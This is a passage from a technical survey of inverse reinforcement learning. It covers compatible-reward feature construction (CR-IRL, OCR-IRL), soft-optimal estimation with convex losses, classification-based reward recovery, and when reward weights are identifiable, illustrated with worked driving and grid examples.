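| Komanduru and Honorio | One reward per state | Samples grow as S²/β², up to logarithms |
| Dexter and colleagues | k coefficients | Samples grow as k²; k and the grid can grow exponentially with dimension |
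| Kamoutsi and colleagues | Reward and value weights | Sampled constraints grow exponentially with dimension |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | SA rewards and a value function | Recordings grow as B²SA/ε² |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | SA rewards and S values | One constraint per demonstrator and one per state-action pair; no new sample bound |

Features can shrink the 2024 program so that computation is polynomial in the number of feature weights, provided that they can express both some acceptable reward and its value function. But the stated error bound still contains SA, so features haven't been proven to reduce the amount of data needed.

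A designer can check a proposed reward and value function on new state-action pairs. If none of 300 random pairs violates its inequality, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all pairs do. But those few pairs might include a junction where a much better route begins, and an optimal policy would take that route. Ruling this out requires a known limit on how fast the slack in the inequalities changes, or features that make the inequalities at a few points imply the rest.

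Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest treating a large optimal ε as a sign that the program needs more features. If the inequalities hold everywhere, a small ε shows that the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour. The features may still be unable to express the expert's true reward, because another reward may explain the same behaviour. A finite sample also can't establish how fast the coefficients of an unknown transition density decay. The designer has to justify the assumed rate from knowledge of the environment, such as how smoothly a car responds to its controls.

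## Building reward features from the expert's policy

The linear programs in the previous section either need a designer to supply reward features or treat the reward of every state and action as a separate unknown. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli proposed building the features from the demonstrations instead in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method, CR-IRL, fits a model of the expert's policy by behavioural cloning. It then finds the rewards under which slight changes to that policy don't increase the expected return, and picks one under which changes reduce it a lot.

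The resulting features are policy-compatible, meaning that the gradient of the expert's return with respect to the policy parameters is zero under any weighted sum of them. Unlike dynamics-compatible features, they don't make planning easier.

### The gradient condition

Suppose the policy π(a|s) has k parameters θ and is differentiable in them. Its score functions, ∇log π(a|s), are k functions that measure how fast the log-probability of an action changes with each parameter. Applying the performance difference lemma to two almost identical policies gives the gradient of the return,

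∇J(θ) = Σ ρ(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a),

where ρ is the expert's discounted occupancy measure and Q is the expert's Q-function. If the expert has the best parameters available, this gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step along it would raise the return.

Each entry of the gradient is a weighted inner product between a score function and Q, with weights ρ. The condition therefore requires Q to be orthogonal to all k score functions. This gives k linear equations in the values of Q. Their solutions form the orthogonal complement of the score functions, and any set of functions that spans this space can serve as Q-features. CR-IRL estimates π and ρ from the demonstrations, so it can solve the equations with standard linear algebra and without knowing the dynamics.

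As an example, take a single state with actions −1, 0 and 1, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(θa). The expert has θ = 0 and chooses each action a third of the time. The score of an action is then a itself, so the condition is

⅓(−Q(−1) + 0·Q(0) + Q(1)) = 0,

or Q(−1) = Q(1). Two features span the solutions. One is 1 for action 0 and 0 for the others, and the other is 0 for action 0 and 1 for the others.

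GIRL, a method from 2016, also used the policy gradient. It took reward features from the designer and chose the weights that made the gradient as small as possible. If the features were poor, no weights could make it zero. CR-IRL avoids this problem by constructing its features so that the gradient is zero.

### From Q-features to reward features

One way to turn a Q-function into a reward is to reverse the Bellman equation, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s′,a′)], which requires the dynamics.

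The other way is potential shaping, with the expert's value function V as the potential. The shaped reward is

r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which is the expert's advantage function. Computing it from a Q-feature φ requires only the policy, since the reward feature is

ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) − Σ π(a′|s)φ(s,a′).

In the three-action example, the first Q-feature becomes −⅓, ⅔ and −⅓ for actions −1, 0 and 1, and the second becomes its negative. This leaves only one reward feature, and the gradient condition doesn't determine its sign.

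Shaping removes the need to know the dynamics, but the advantage still depends on them. An action's advantage includes the effects of everything the action led to in the original environment. If turning towards the motorway was advantageous, the learned reward still favours that turn after a closure means it leads to the back road instead. Metelli and colleagues argue that the advantage transfers better than the Q-function because it is more local. However, Metelli acknowledges in a master's thesis, also titled *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that the experiments didn't test transfer.

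### Choosing a reward by its curvature

A zero gradient can mean that the expert has the worst parameters rather than the best. If action 0 earns 1 and the others earn 0, the return in the example is

J(θ) = 1/(e^θ + 1 + e^(−θ)).

J(θ) is highest at the expert's parameter, θ = 0, where its second derivative is −2/9. If the other two actions earn 1 and action 0 earns 0, the return is 1 − J(θ), which is lowest at θ = 0 and has a second derivative of +2/9 there. CR-IRL therefore picks the sign that rewards action 0.

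With several parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian. The expert is at a local maximum if the Hessian is negative definite, meaning the return curves downwards in every direction. Among these rewards, Metelli and colleagues prefer the one with the sharpest curvature, so that small deviations from the expert's parameters lower the return as much as possible. They fix the length of the weight vector because doubling a reward also doubles the curvature of the return.

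CR-IRL can estimate the Hessian from demonstrations using the formula

E[(∇log p(τ) ∇log p(τ)ᵀ + ∇²log p(τ)) R(τ)],

where τ is a trajectory, p(τ) is its probability and R(τ) is its total reward. The transition probabilities are factors of p(τ), but they don't depend on θ and drop out when we differentiate the logarithm. In the example, the factor in front of R is a² − ⅔. For action 0 it is −⅔, and that action has probability ⅓, which gives −2/9 again.

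There are several ways to measure sharpness. One is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and minimising it makes the flattest direction as curved as possible. This fails when some parameters have no effect on the return, because an eigenvalue is then always zero. Another is the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. Minimising either one leads to a semidefinite program, which is too slow to solve for most realistic problems.

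As a shortcut, CR-IRL computes a Hessian for each reward feature. It discards features whose return curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and reverses the sign of those whose return only curves upwards. It then weights each remaining feature in proportion to the size of its trace. For example, two features with traces of −3 and −4 get weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The shortcut can miss the best reward, which may need one of the discarded features.

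Even a negative definite Hessian guarantees only a local maximum. Suppose the actions run from −2 to 2, and the rewards are 1 for action 0, −0.5 for actions ±1 and 0.2 for actions ±2. At θ = 0 the gradient is zero and the second derivative is −0.04, but the expert earns only 0.08. A policy with a large θ nearly always chooses action 2 and earns almost 0.2. CR-IRL would choose a sharper reward in this case, but Metelli and colleagues don't prove that the expert is globally optimal under the rewards CR-IRL selects.

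### The original experiments

Metelli and colleagues tested CR-IRL on three standard tasks. They trained new policies on the learned reward and measured how fast those policies improved. LPAL, one of the baselines, is a linear program that returns a policy but no reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Baselines | Result for CR-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: deliver a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid | 100 | True reward, cloning, maximum entropy IRL, LPAL | Faster learning than with the true reward, even when the expert's policy included 10% random actions |
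| One-dimensional linear quadratic control | 20 | True reward, advantage function, GIRL with two sets of features | Came closer to the expert's parameter, and faster, when the expert's actions varied little |
| Car on the Hill: rock a weak car up a slope | 20 | True reward, cloning | Faster learning than with the true reward; better policies than cloning when the expert was noisy |

An advantage function gives credit immediately after a good choice, whereas the true reward in Car on the Hill is zero until the car reaches the top or fails. The advantage function is therefore easier to learn from, but it was derived from an expert who had already solved the task. Learning faster with CR-IRL's reward than with the true reward doesn't mean that CR-IRL recovered a better description of what the expert wants.

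The comparison in Taxi also favoured CR-IRL, because maximum entropy IRL and LPAL had to use the features that CR-IRL had built. Metelli tried 100 general-purpose features, computed from how the states connect. With those features, LPAL outperformed the curvature criterion, whether or not the expert was noisy. So the curvature criterion seems to work well only with the features from the gradient condition.

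In the control task, CR-IRL led to a parameter well away from the optimum when the variance of the expert's actions was 1 instead of 0.01. The average return barely fell, because with so much noise the parameter had little effect on it.

### Multi-step skills

People often describe a task as a sequence of skills. In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill that lasts for several steps. It has its own policy and a termination rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. When an option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one.

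*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) extends CR-IRL to demonstrations that record which option the expert was using. The method, OCR-IRL, applies the gradient condition to the parameters of the options' policies and adds a second condition for the parameters of the termination rules. If the expert could gain by stopping an option slightly earlier or later, the gradient for the termination parameters would not be zero. The Q-features must satisfy both conditions.

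The shaping step also changes because the value of a state now depends on which option is in use. OCR-IRL therefore produces a separate reward for each option. It computes one Hessian for the policies and another for the termination rules and scales their traces so that neither dominates the choice of weights.

Hwang and colleagues first tested this in a grid of four rooms, using 50 demonstrations. A policy trained on the learned reward improved faster than one trained on the true reward or on the reward from maximum entropy IRL. They then moved the goal within its room and trained on a mixture of the new task's true reward and the OCR-IRL reward. The best mixture they tried gave the OCR-IRL reward a weight of 0.8. This shows that the learned reward can speed up learning on a related task, but it doesn't show that the learned reward can replace the true reward, which supplied the remaining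 weight.

For Car on the Hill, the researchers split the task into two options, gaining speed in the valley and driving to the top, and used 20 demonstrations of each. OCR-IRL was more robust than behavioral cloning when the expert took random actions. But plain CR-IRL had already shown the same advantage on this task, so the result doesn't establish that the options helped. OCR-IRL also has to be given its options, which another algorithm had learned for the four rooms and the researchers designed by hand for the car.

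### How the policy model shapes the answer

CR-IRL's main computational advantage is that it doesn't plan for each candidate reward. For k policy parameters and D distinct state-action pairs in the demonstrations, its running time grows as the larger of k²D² and D³. With 240 parameters and 1,000 pairs, that is about 60 billion steps, ignoring constants. Getting a policy from the final reward still requires planning once.

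The designer must choose a differentiable policy model, and this choice determines how many rewards the gradient condition rules out. Each policy parameter adds at most one equation. The Taxi model has 240 parameters, but only 195 independent combinations of them affect the noise-free expert's action probabilities. The task has 500 states and six actions, so even demonstrations that covered all 3,000 state-action pairs would leave 3,000 − 195 = 2,805 dimensions of possible Q-functions.

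A more flexible model leaves fewer dimensions, but those that remain may contain no useful reward. Suppose we give the three-action model another parameter, which raises or lowers the probability of action 0. The gradient condition then also requires Q(0) to equal the average of Q(−1) and Q(1), so all three values must be equal. Subtracting V leaves a reward of zero.

The same thing happens in larger environments. Metelli proves that even the most flexible model leaves at least one dimension for each state. When every action has positive probability, these dimensions span the functions that depend only on the state, and the shaping step removes all of them. Reversing the Bellman equation instead would give only a shaped version of the zero reward.

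The reward for action 0 in the original example therefore came from the restrictions of the model. The expert chose all three actions equally often, but the model allowed shifts only towards −1 or 1, not towards 0, so CR-IRL treated the even split as a deliberate balance. The resulting reward was ⅔ for action 0 and −⅓ for the others. Always choosing action 0 earns ⅔ under this reward, while the expert earns 0 on average, so the non-compatibility is ⅔ and the expert is optimal only among the policies in the model.

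Such restrictions can be useful if the expert's randomness is noise. When a model fixes the spread of the expert's actions and lets only their average vary, the average represents what the expert intended. This may help explain why CR-IRL did better than cloning when the experts were noisy.

### State-action pairs the expert never visits

The gradient condition gives no weight to unvisited state-action pairs, so CR-IRL defines the reward only on the pairs in the demonstrations. To plan with this reward, a designer has to assign rewards to the other pairs. In finite environments, Metelli and colleagues suggest a large negative reward for unvisited pairs. In continuous environments, they average the rewards of the nearest recorded pairs and can add a penalty that grows with the distance to those pairs.

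This penalty can matter as much as the features. In the control task, learning was slow and erratic without it. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, and the cloned policy gives it a probability of 1, that action's advantage is zero. Any preference for that action over the others must then come from the penalty.

The penalty also discourages good choices that the expert happened not to make. In Car on the Hill, the expert never visited most of the region where the true reward is 1, so the learned reward penalised the unvisited part. In Taxi, CR-IRL's performance with a noisy expert depended on the number of demonstrations. Metelli attributes this to longer records containing more of the expert's mistakes, which are then not penalised.

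### Missing guarantees and later work

Metelli and colleagues give no bound on the number of demonstrations needed for a good reward. Metelli lists the effect of errors in the cloned policy on the features as an open problem. In the three-action example, 100 demonstrations typically leave an error of about 0.1 in θ. If θ is estimated as 0.1 instead of 0, the gradient condition excludes the reward of 1 for action 0 and 0 for the others, even if that is the true reward. It still allows a close substitute that gives action 1 a reward of 0.06 instead of 0. But in larger problems, no theorem guarantees that a close substitute exists or that the curvature criterion would select it.

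Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, obtained sample bounds for a different problem. They also used the policy gradient and behavioural cloning, but they took the reward features as given and observed an agent that was still learning. If the agent follows the gradient, each change in its policy gives information about its reward. Suppose an agent in the three-action example starts at θ = 0 and its reward is w·a. The gradient is 2w/3, so with a step size of 0.3, θ changes by 0.2w. If θ rises by 0.1, w must be 0.5.

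An optimal expert's gradient is zero, so it provides no such measurement. Ramponi and colleagues prove that, for a single learning step with a known step size and a Gaussian policy, the error in the reward weights shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. Their proof requires every combination of reward features to have a measurable effect on the gradient. The bound doesn't carry over to CR-IRL, which has to build its features and choose among rewards that all have a zero gradient.

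In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) find features without using the policy gradient. The candidates are the state variables, their squares and their products. A policy that matches the expert's averages for all of these also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits. To limit the set, they estimate the probability of each demonstration and keep the features that best predict it.

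On CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole and the maximum score is 500, policies trained with the selected features averaged 455, compared with 115 for all the candidate features and 93 for features chosen by hand. On two other control tasks, the selected features did about as well as the full set. However, the method trains a policy with reinforcement learning in each of 100 rounds, so it requires the repeated planning that CR-IRL avoids.

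## Noisy experts: convex estimation and which rewards can be recovered

Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 80% of trips and the back road on the other 20%. If the driver is exactly optimal, the two roads must be equally good, because an optimal driver never takes the worse one. The inferred preference is then zero, as it would be if the driver took the motorway on 99% of trips. Under a soft-optimal model, the percentages are instead evidence of how much the driver prefers the motorway.

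A soft-optimal policy maximises the expected total reward plus λ times the policy's total entropy. The entropy in a state is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero if the policy always takes the same action there and largest if it takes all actions equally often. The number λ is the temperature. The resulting policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

where Q satisfies the usual Bellman equation with this "soft" V. With a single decision, Q is just the reward. Dividing one choice probability by the other removes V, so

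r(motorway) − r(back road) = λ log(0.8/0.2) = λ log 4.

The difference is about 1.39 at a temperature of 1 and 2.77 at a temperature of 2. Researchers can't separate the size of the reward from the temperature using choices alone, so they usually set λ to 1.

Economists derived the same formula from a different model, called dynamic discrete choice. In this model the agent always takes the best action, but each option's reward includes a random shock that the agent sees and the analyst doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale 1, the two models predict the same recorded behaviour. The analyst therefore can't tell from any amount of this data whether the driver chose the back road at random or for a reason the analyst couldn't see, such as a parcel to deliver there.

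The soft value of a state rises with the number of actions available there. Suppose neither road has any reward, but the motorway leads to three exits and the back road to one. At λ = 1 the motorway has a soft value of log 3 and the back road 0, so a soft-optimal driver takes the motorway 75% of the time. An observer who ignored the exits would infer a preference for the motorway itself. Listing the same exit twice would also change the inferred reward.

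### A convex loss

Let the reward be φ·θ, let μᴱ be the expert's feature expectations, and let J*(θ) now be the highest achievable sum of reward and entropy bonus. A natural loss for estimating θ is

L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·μᴱ.

The expert's reward plus entropy bonus, θ·μᴱ + λH(πᴱ), can't exceed J*(θ). So L(θ) is at least λH(πᴱ), with equality exactly when the expert is soft-optimal under θ. L(θ) exceeds this bound by λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the soft-optimal policy for θ. The KL divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another, and is zero if they are the same.

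The loss is convex for the same reason as the non-compatibility score, since the entropy bonus of a fixed policy doesn't depend on θ. The gradient is

∇L(θ) = μ(π_θ) − μᴱ,

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for θ. It is the difference between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations.

In the driving example, let the only feature be 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road. At λ = 1 the loss is log(1 + e^θ) − 0.8θ. At θ = 0 the learner takes the motorway half the time, so the gradient is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and gradient descent raises θ to log 4. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50, the entropy of an 80–20 split. The zero reward, which is consistent with every exactly optimal expert, now fits only a driver who takes both roads equally often.

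If the expert always takes the motorway, the loss keeps falling as θ grows and has no minimum. This can also happen by chance, because a driver who takes the motorway 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of taking it on all of ten trips. Designers can avoid infinite weights by limiting the length of θ.

### The cost of each gradient

Convexity prevents gradient descent from getting stuck in a poor local minimum, but each step still requires μ(π_θ). Computing it exactly takes a full round of planning, followed by a forward pass to find how often π_θ visits each state.

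In a linear MDP, the soft Q-function is linear in φ, because the expectation of any function of the next state is linear in φ. The learner can therefore fit d weights per stage by least squares, as in ordinary planning. It can then estimate μ(π_θ) by running the policy in the environment or a simulator.

Linear Bellman completeness isn't enough for this. Suppose two roads have the same features, but one leads to a single exit and the other to two, and every exit has a feature of 1. The best exit is worth θ on both roads, so completeness holds. But at λ = 1 the roads' soft values are θ and θ + log 2, and no function of their features can give the two roads different values.

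The learner can alternate small improvements to the policy with small changes to θ, as in the game between a reward player and a policy player, rather than finish planning before each change of θ. If both players' regrets grow as √K over K rounds, the loss at the average θ is within order 1/√K of its minimum. Moulin and colleagues proved a policy regret of order √K in discounted linear MDPs, but they used it to bound the return of the learned policy, not the loss of the learned reward.

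### Matching features or maximising likelihood

Another way to estimate θ is by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. With unlimited data, both methods have the same solution. For a single recorded trajectory, the two losses are related by

−λ log(probability of the actions) = J*(θ) − θ·(feature totals) + Σ (V(s′) − E[V(s′)]).

The last sum measures luck, or how much better the states, including the starting state, turned out than the driver could have expected. In a deterministic environment it is zero, so the two methods give the same estimate from any dataset.

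When transitions are random, the likelihood loss may not be convex. Suppose a driver can take a road that always leads to town Y or one that leads to X or Y with equal probability. Each town has two car parks, one with no reward and one with a reward, which is θ_X in X and θ_Y in Y. The only recording shows the driver taking the uncertain road, arriving in Y and choosing the car park with reward θ_Y. The likelihood loss is 1.29 at (θ_X, θ_Y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them, where a convex function could be at most the average of the two losses, 1.39.

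The convex loss has a different drawback. Luck in the recordings makes its estimates noisier. Suppose one route has a fast lane that is open on one trip in ten, and the feature is 1 when the driver uses that lane. Maximum likelihood uses how often the driver takes the route, which is 80% of trips, while the convex loss uses how often the driver reaches the fast lane, which is about 8%. The convex loss needs about 46 times as many recordings for the same accuracy.

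Whether any method can be both as accurate as possible and computationally tractable with random transitions is an open question, even for finite environments.

### How quickly the estimate improves

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the curvature of the loss at its minimum. If the loss is nearly flat, many values of θ fit almost equally well. For a single choice between two roads, the second derivative is p(1 − p)/λ, where p is the probability of taking the motorway. At p = 0.8 and λ = 1 it is 0.16.

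With several weights, the curvature is a matrix H of second derivatives. Assume that the learner knows the dynamics, that the features and weights are bounded, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Then, once the number of demonstrations n is large enough, the squared error satisfies

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ a constant × d* log(1/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a term of order 1/n². Here θ* minimises the loss for unlimited data. The effective dimension d* is the trace of ΣH⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the expert's feature totals. For a soft-optimal expert in a deterministic environment, d* = λd.

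Doubling the data therefore halves the squared error. In the motorway example, the typical error in θ is about 2.5/√n, or 0.25 after 100 trips and 0.025 after 10,000. The KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories also falls as 1/n. The expert doesn't have to visit every state. In general, no estimator can achieve a squared error below order λd/n, so in deterministic environments the convex loss is optimal up to constants and logarithms.

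How many demonstrations are enough depends on how random the expert is. At 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 1,850 trips for the 80% driver and about 30,000 for a driver who takes the motorway 99% of the time, because the curvature falls to 0.0099. The second driver clearly prefers the motorway, but the size of the preference is hard to estimate. A 99% share implies a difference of 4.6 and a 99.9% share a difference of 6.9, and it takes many trips to tell these shares apart.

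If the expert isn't soft-optimal under any θ, the estimate approaches the weights whose trajectories are closest to the expert's in KL divergence, and more data doesn't shrink the remaining mismatch. In the five-action example from the comparison of SPOIL and cloning, the best weight is zero and the KL divergence stays at about 0.7, even though the learner matches the expert's return.

If only the reward matters, the entropy bonus adds a bias. When the true reward is in the class, the learner's shortfall is at most λ times the largest possible difference in entropy, plus twice the error in estimating the expert's return. With 10 stages and 10 actions, total entropy is at most 10 log 10 ≈ 23, so λ = 0.01 adds at most about 0.23 to the shortfall. Shrinking λ in proportion to 1/√n keeps the overall error at order 1/√n.

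### Classification and regression instead of repeated planning

The learner can avoid planning for each candidate reward by estimating the expert's policy π first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) does this for discounted problems with finitely many actions and a temperature of 1. It starts from the fact that the reward r(s, a) = log π(a|s) explains the expert perfectly. Under this reward, exp(r) sums to 1 over the actions in every state, so the soft value is zero everywhere and the soft-optimal policy is π.

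This explanation is trivial, because it treats every choice as a matter of immediate reward. All the other explanations have the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where V can be any bounded function of the state and turns out to be the soft value function of r. The formula for the feasible set of an exactly optimal expert had the same V terms, along with a penalty of any size for each action the expert avoids. Here log π replaces those penalties, so the expert's choice probabilities determine their sizes and only V remains free.

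To settle V, the designer adds a normalisation: in every state, the average reward under a chosen reference policy must be zero. The simplest version picks one reference action in each state and sets its reward to zero. V then solves a linear equation, and the algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and let û(s,a) be the logarithm of its predicted probability.
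2. Start with v(s,a) = 0. Label each recorded transition with the reference policy's average of γv(s′,a′) − û(s′,a′), fit a new v(s,a) to the labels by regression, and repeat K times.
3. Let V(s) be the reference policy's average of γv(s,a) − û(s,a), and return r(s,a) = û(s,a) + V(s) − γv(s,a).

Suppose the motorway has a fast lane and a slow lane, the back road has one lane, and the trip ends after the driver picks a lane. The driver takes the motorway on 80% of trips and then picks the fast lane 75% of the time. The designer assigns zero reward to the slow lane, the back road's lane and the turn onto the back road, and sets γ = 0.9. The fast lane then has a reward of log 3 ≈ 1.10, and being on the motorway has a value of −log 0.25 ≈ 1.39. At the junction, the preference for the motorway is log 4 ≈ 1.39, of which 0.9 × 1.39 ≈ 1.25 comes from the lanes ahead and the remaining 0.14 is the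 reward for the turn itself.

The regressions work if the class of functions for v contains each regression's exact target. Van der Laan and colleagues assume this condition, which is a form of Bellman completeness. In a linear MDP, linear functions of φ satisfy it for any classifier the designer uses, because each target is the expectation of a function of the next state.

If the features don't distinguish the two turns, both get the average label, 0.8 × 1.39 ≈ 1.11. The value of the lanes ahead then cancels when the algorithm compares the turns, so the algorithm assigns the full 1.39 to the turn onto the motorway. A planner using this reward would count the lanes twice and take the motorway on 93% of trips.

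The theorem bounds the error in v by

e₀/(1−γ) + γᴷ × (initial error) + Σ γ^(K−k) e_k,

where e₀ is the classifier's error in log π and e_k is the error of the k-th regression. With γ = 0.9 and errors of 0.01, the first and last terms add up to at most 0.2. With γ = 0.97, they add up to at most 0.67. The middle term becomes negligible when K grows in proportion to log n. For classes with d parameters, the total error shrinks roughly as √(d/n).

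The classifier's error in log-probability can be large for rare actions. Estimating a probability of 1% as 2% changes its logarithm by 0.69, as much as estimating 40% as 80%. The theory assumes that the log-probabilities are bounded, which excludes experts who give any action zero probability. The data must also cover the states and actions that the reference policy reaches.

In experiments on small grids with γ = 0.97, van der Laan and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy IRL, which fits the same soft-optimal model by gradient steps. The table gives the average error over 100 runs, measured on the differences between Q-values, which don't depend on the normalisation.

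| Grid and reward | Error, maximum entropy | Error, classification and regression | Correct most likely action, maximum entropy | Correct most likely action, classification and regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, linear | 0.17 | 0.13 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8, linear | 0.27 | 0.017 | 86% | 93% |
| 8 × 8, nonlinear | 0.83 | 0.23 | 50% | 90% |

The nonlinear test favoured the new method, because the baseline could represent only linear rewards. The paper also reports this test's results inconsistently. Its table gives correlations with the true Q-differences of 0.98 for the new method and 0.56 for the baseline, but its text gives 0.73 and 0.83. Both methods received the true transition probabilities, so the experiments didn't test learning v from recorded transitions alone.

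### Questions that need no normalisation

Some uses of a reward don't require choosing V. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses log π directly to compare policies in the original environment. In the lanes example, the normalised reward gives the motorway and fast lane a total of 0.14 + 0.9 × 1.10 ≈ 1.13, and the back road a total of 0. With log π as the reward, the totals are −0.48 and −1.61, which also differ by 1.13.

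They also construct confidence intervals for such differences. Flexible classifiers and regressions usually introduce bias, so the estimator includes a correction that removes the main effect of this bias. The intervals are valid for large samples if the nuisance estimates converge quickly enough, every action has at least some minimum probability, and the analyst knows γ.

Log π even works for some changes to the available actions. If the fast lane closes and the driver replans, both rewards predict that the driver will take the motorway on 53% of trips.

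The two rewards give different predictions when the dynamics change. Suppose a closure diverts the turn for the motorway onto the back road. The normalised reward assigns that turn a value of 0.14, so it again predicts a share of 53%. Log π still contains the full preference of 1.39 and predicts 80%. The normalised reward is right only if its reference actions are worth zero. If the slow lane is worth −1, the turn is worth 1.04 and the correct share is 74%. All of these rewards fit demonstrations from the original environment equally well.

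### Which weights the behaviour determines

A linear reward restricts the choice of V, because the resulting reward must still be a weighted sum of the features. Sometimes this is enough to determine the weights. A direction ξ is unidentifiable if moving θ along it doesn't change the soft-optimal behaviour. The unidentifiable directions are exactly those with Hξ = 0, which make up the null space of H.

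The reason is that

ξᵀHξ = (1/λ) Σ E[A_ξ(s,a)²],

where A_ξ is the advantage of each action under π_θ when the reward is φ·ξ. The sum is zero only if every action is equally good under φ·ξ wherever the policy goes. Adding φ·ξ to the reward then amounts to potential shaping. The null space is the same for every θ, so a designer who knows the dynamics can compute it at θ = 0, before collecting any demonstrations.

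The original motorway junction had two features, a constant and an indicator for being on the motorway at stage 2. The constant feature has the same total on every trip, so its weight cannot be recovered. But the indicator's weight can be, because the driver takes the motorway 80% of the time, which requires a weight of log 4 at λ = 1.

Those two features didn't fit the dynamics, and adding a feature for heading towards the motorway at stage 1 solved that problem. Now a driver who heads towards the motorway always gets there, so only the sum of the two motorway weights affects the choice. The curvature for these weights is

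0.16 × [1 1; 1 1],

and its null space contains (1, −1). The driver might value heading for the motorway at 1.39 and being on it at 0, or the reverse. The feature that made planning possible also made the reward ambiguous.

### Why features that ease planning leave rewards ambiguous

Linear MDPs have this problem in general. In a discounted linear MDP, the expected next value of any function V is linear in the features, so E[V(s′)] = φ(s,a)·w for some w. Suppose V itself is also linear in the features, with V(s) = φ(s,a)·u for every action a. Then the shaping term is

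V(s) − γE[V(s′)] = φ(s,a)·(u − γw),

which is another linear reward. Adding it to the true reward changes the weights but not the behaviour.

The converse also holds. If φ·ξ is a shaping term for some V, then V(s) = φ(s,a)·(ξ + γw), so V is linear in the features. Therefore, if no feature is redundant and the expert's behaviour covers every state and action, the number of unidentifiable directions equals the number of independent functions of the state alone that the features can express.

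At least one direction is always unidentifiable. Transition probabilities sum to 1, so the sum of φ(s,a)·μ(s′) over next states is 1 for every state and action, and the features can express a constant. This ambiguity is harmless because a constant reward doesn't affect any decision. At the other extreme, a separate feature for every state-action pair can express every function of the state. With 100 states and 4 actions, 100 of the 400 directions are unidentifiable.

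Outside linear MDPs, the features may express V but not its expected next value. Shaping then produces a reward that is not linear in the features, which is why the two original features at the junction determined the motorway's weight. But the designer can rely on that weight only if the driver cares about being on the motorway and not about heading for it. Leaving out a feature removes the ambiguity by assuming that its weight is zero.

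### Learning from a second environment

As before, a closure that sends every car to the back road can show which part of the trip the driver values. A driver who values heading for the motorway still makes the turn on 80% of trips, while one who values being on the motorway makes the turn on 50%.

With demonstrations from two environments, a direction stays unidentifiable only if it is in the null space of both curvature matrices, H₁ and H₂. The weights are therefore all identifiable if H₁ + H₂ has full rank. In finite discounted environments, we can also check this without computing a policy. Let Φ be the table of features, with one row for each state-action pair, and let Dᵢ be the matrix that turns V into V(s) − γEᵢ[V(s′)] in environment i. A direction ξ is unidentifiable if Φξ = D₁V₁ = D₂V₂ for some V₁ and V₂. So, if the expert's behaviour covers every state and action, the weights are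 identifiable exactly when the block matrix

[Φ −D₁ 0; Φ 0 −D₂]

has rank d + 2S. A constant feature always prevents this, because a constant reward is a shaping term in every environment. The designer has to drop it or fix its weight.

Full rank doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, because the second environment may be too similar to the first. Suppose the driver values heading for the motorway at 0.41 and being on it at 0.98. The designer observes 1,000 trips on the open road and 1,000 during a partial closure, when the turn leads to the motorway with probability q. From the driver's choices, the designer can estimate 0.41 + 0.98 = 1.39 in the first case and 0.41 + 0.98q in the second.

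With a full closure (q = 0), the typical error in the value of being on the motorway is about 0.10. If q = 0.9, the two sums differ by only a tenth of that value, and the error is about 1.1, larger than the value itself. Matching the accuracy of the full closure would then take more than 100 times as many trips. A designer who can choose the second environment should therefore pick one that makes the smallest eigenvalue of H₁ + H₂ large, so that no direction remains nearly flat.

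### Sparse and low-rank rewards

When a second environment isn't available, the designer can prefer simple rewards, such as sparse ones. A sparse reward is zero for most state-action pairs, as when only reaching a goal is rewarded. Shaping usually makes a sparse reward nonzero for many more pairs, so the sparsest reward that explains the expert's behavior may be the true one.

Suppose a robot moves on a large grid with four actions. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. The true reward is 1 for any action taken at the goal, so it has four nonzero entries. An equivalent version rewards the robot for moving towards the goal instead. Any action from the four neighbouring squares may lead there, so this version has 16 nonzero entries. Choosing the version with fewer nonzero entries therefore correctly selects the true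 reward.

Searching over all patterns of zeros quickly becomes infeasible, so a common substitute is to minimise the sum of the absolute rewards. The reward log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] is linear in V, so in a finite environment with known dynamics this minimisation is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But it may not find the sparsest reward. At γ = 0.9, the absolute rewards sum to 4 for the goal version and only 3.6 for the less sparse version with 16 entries.

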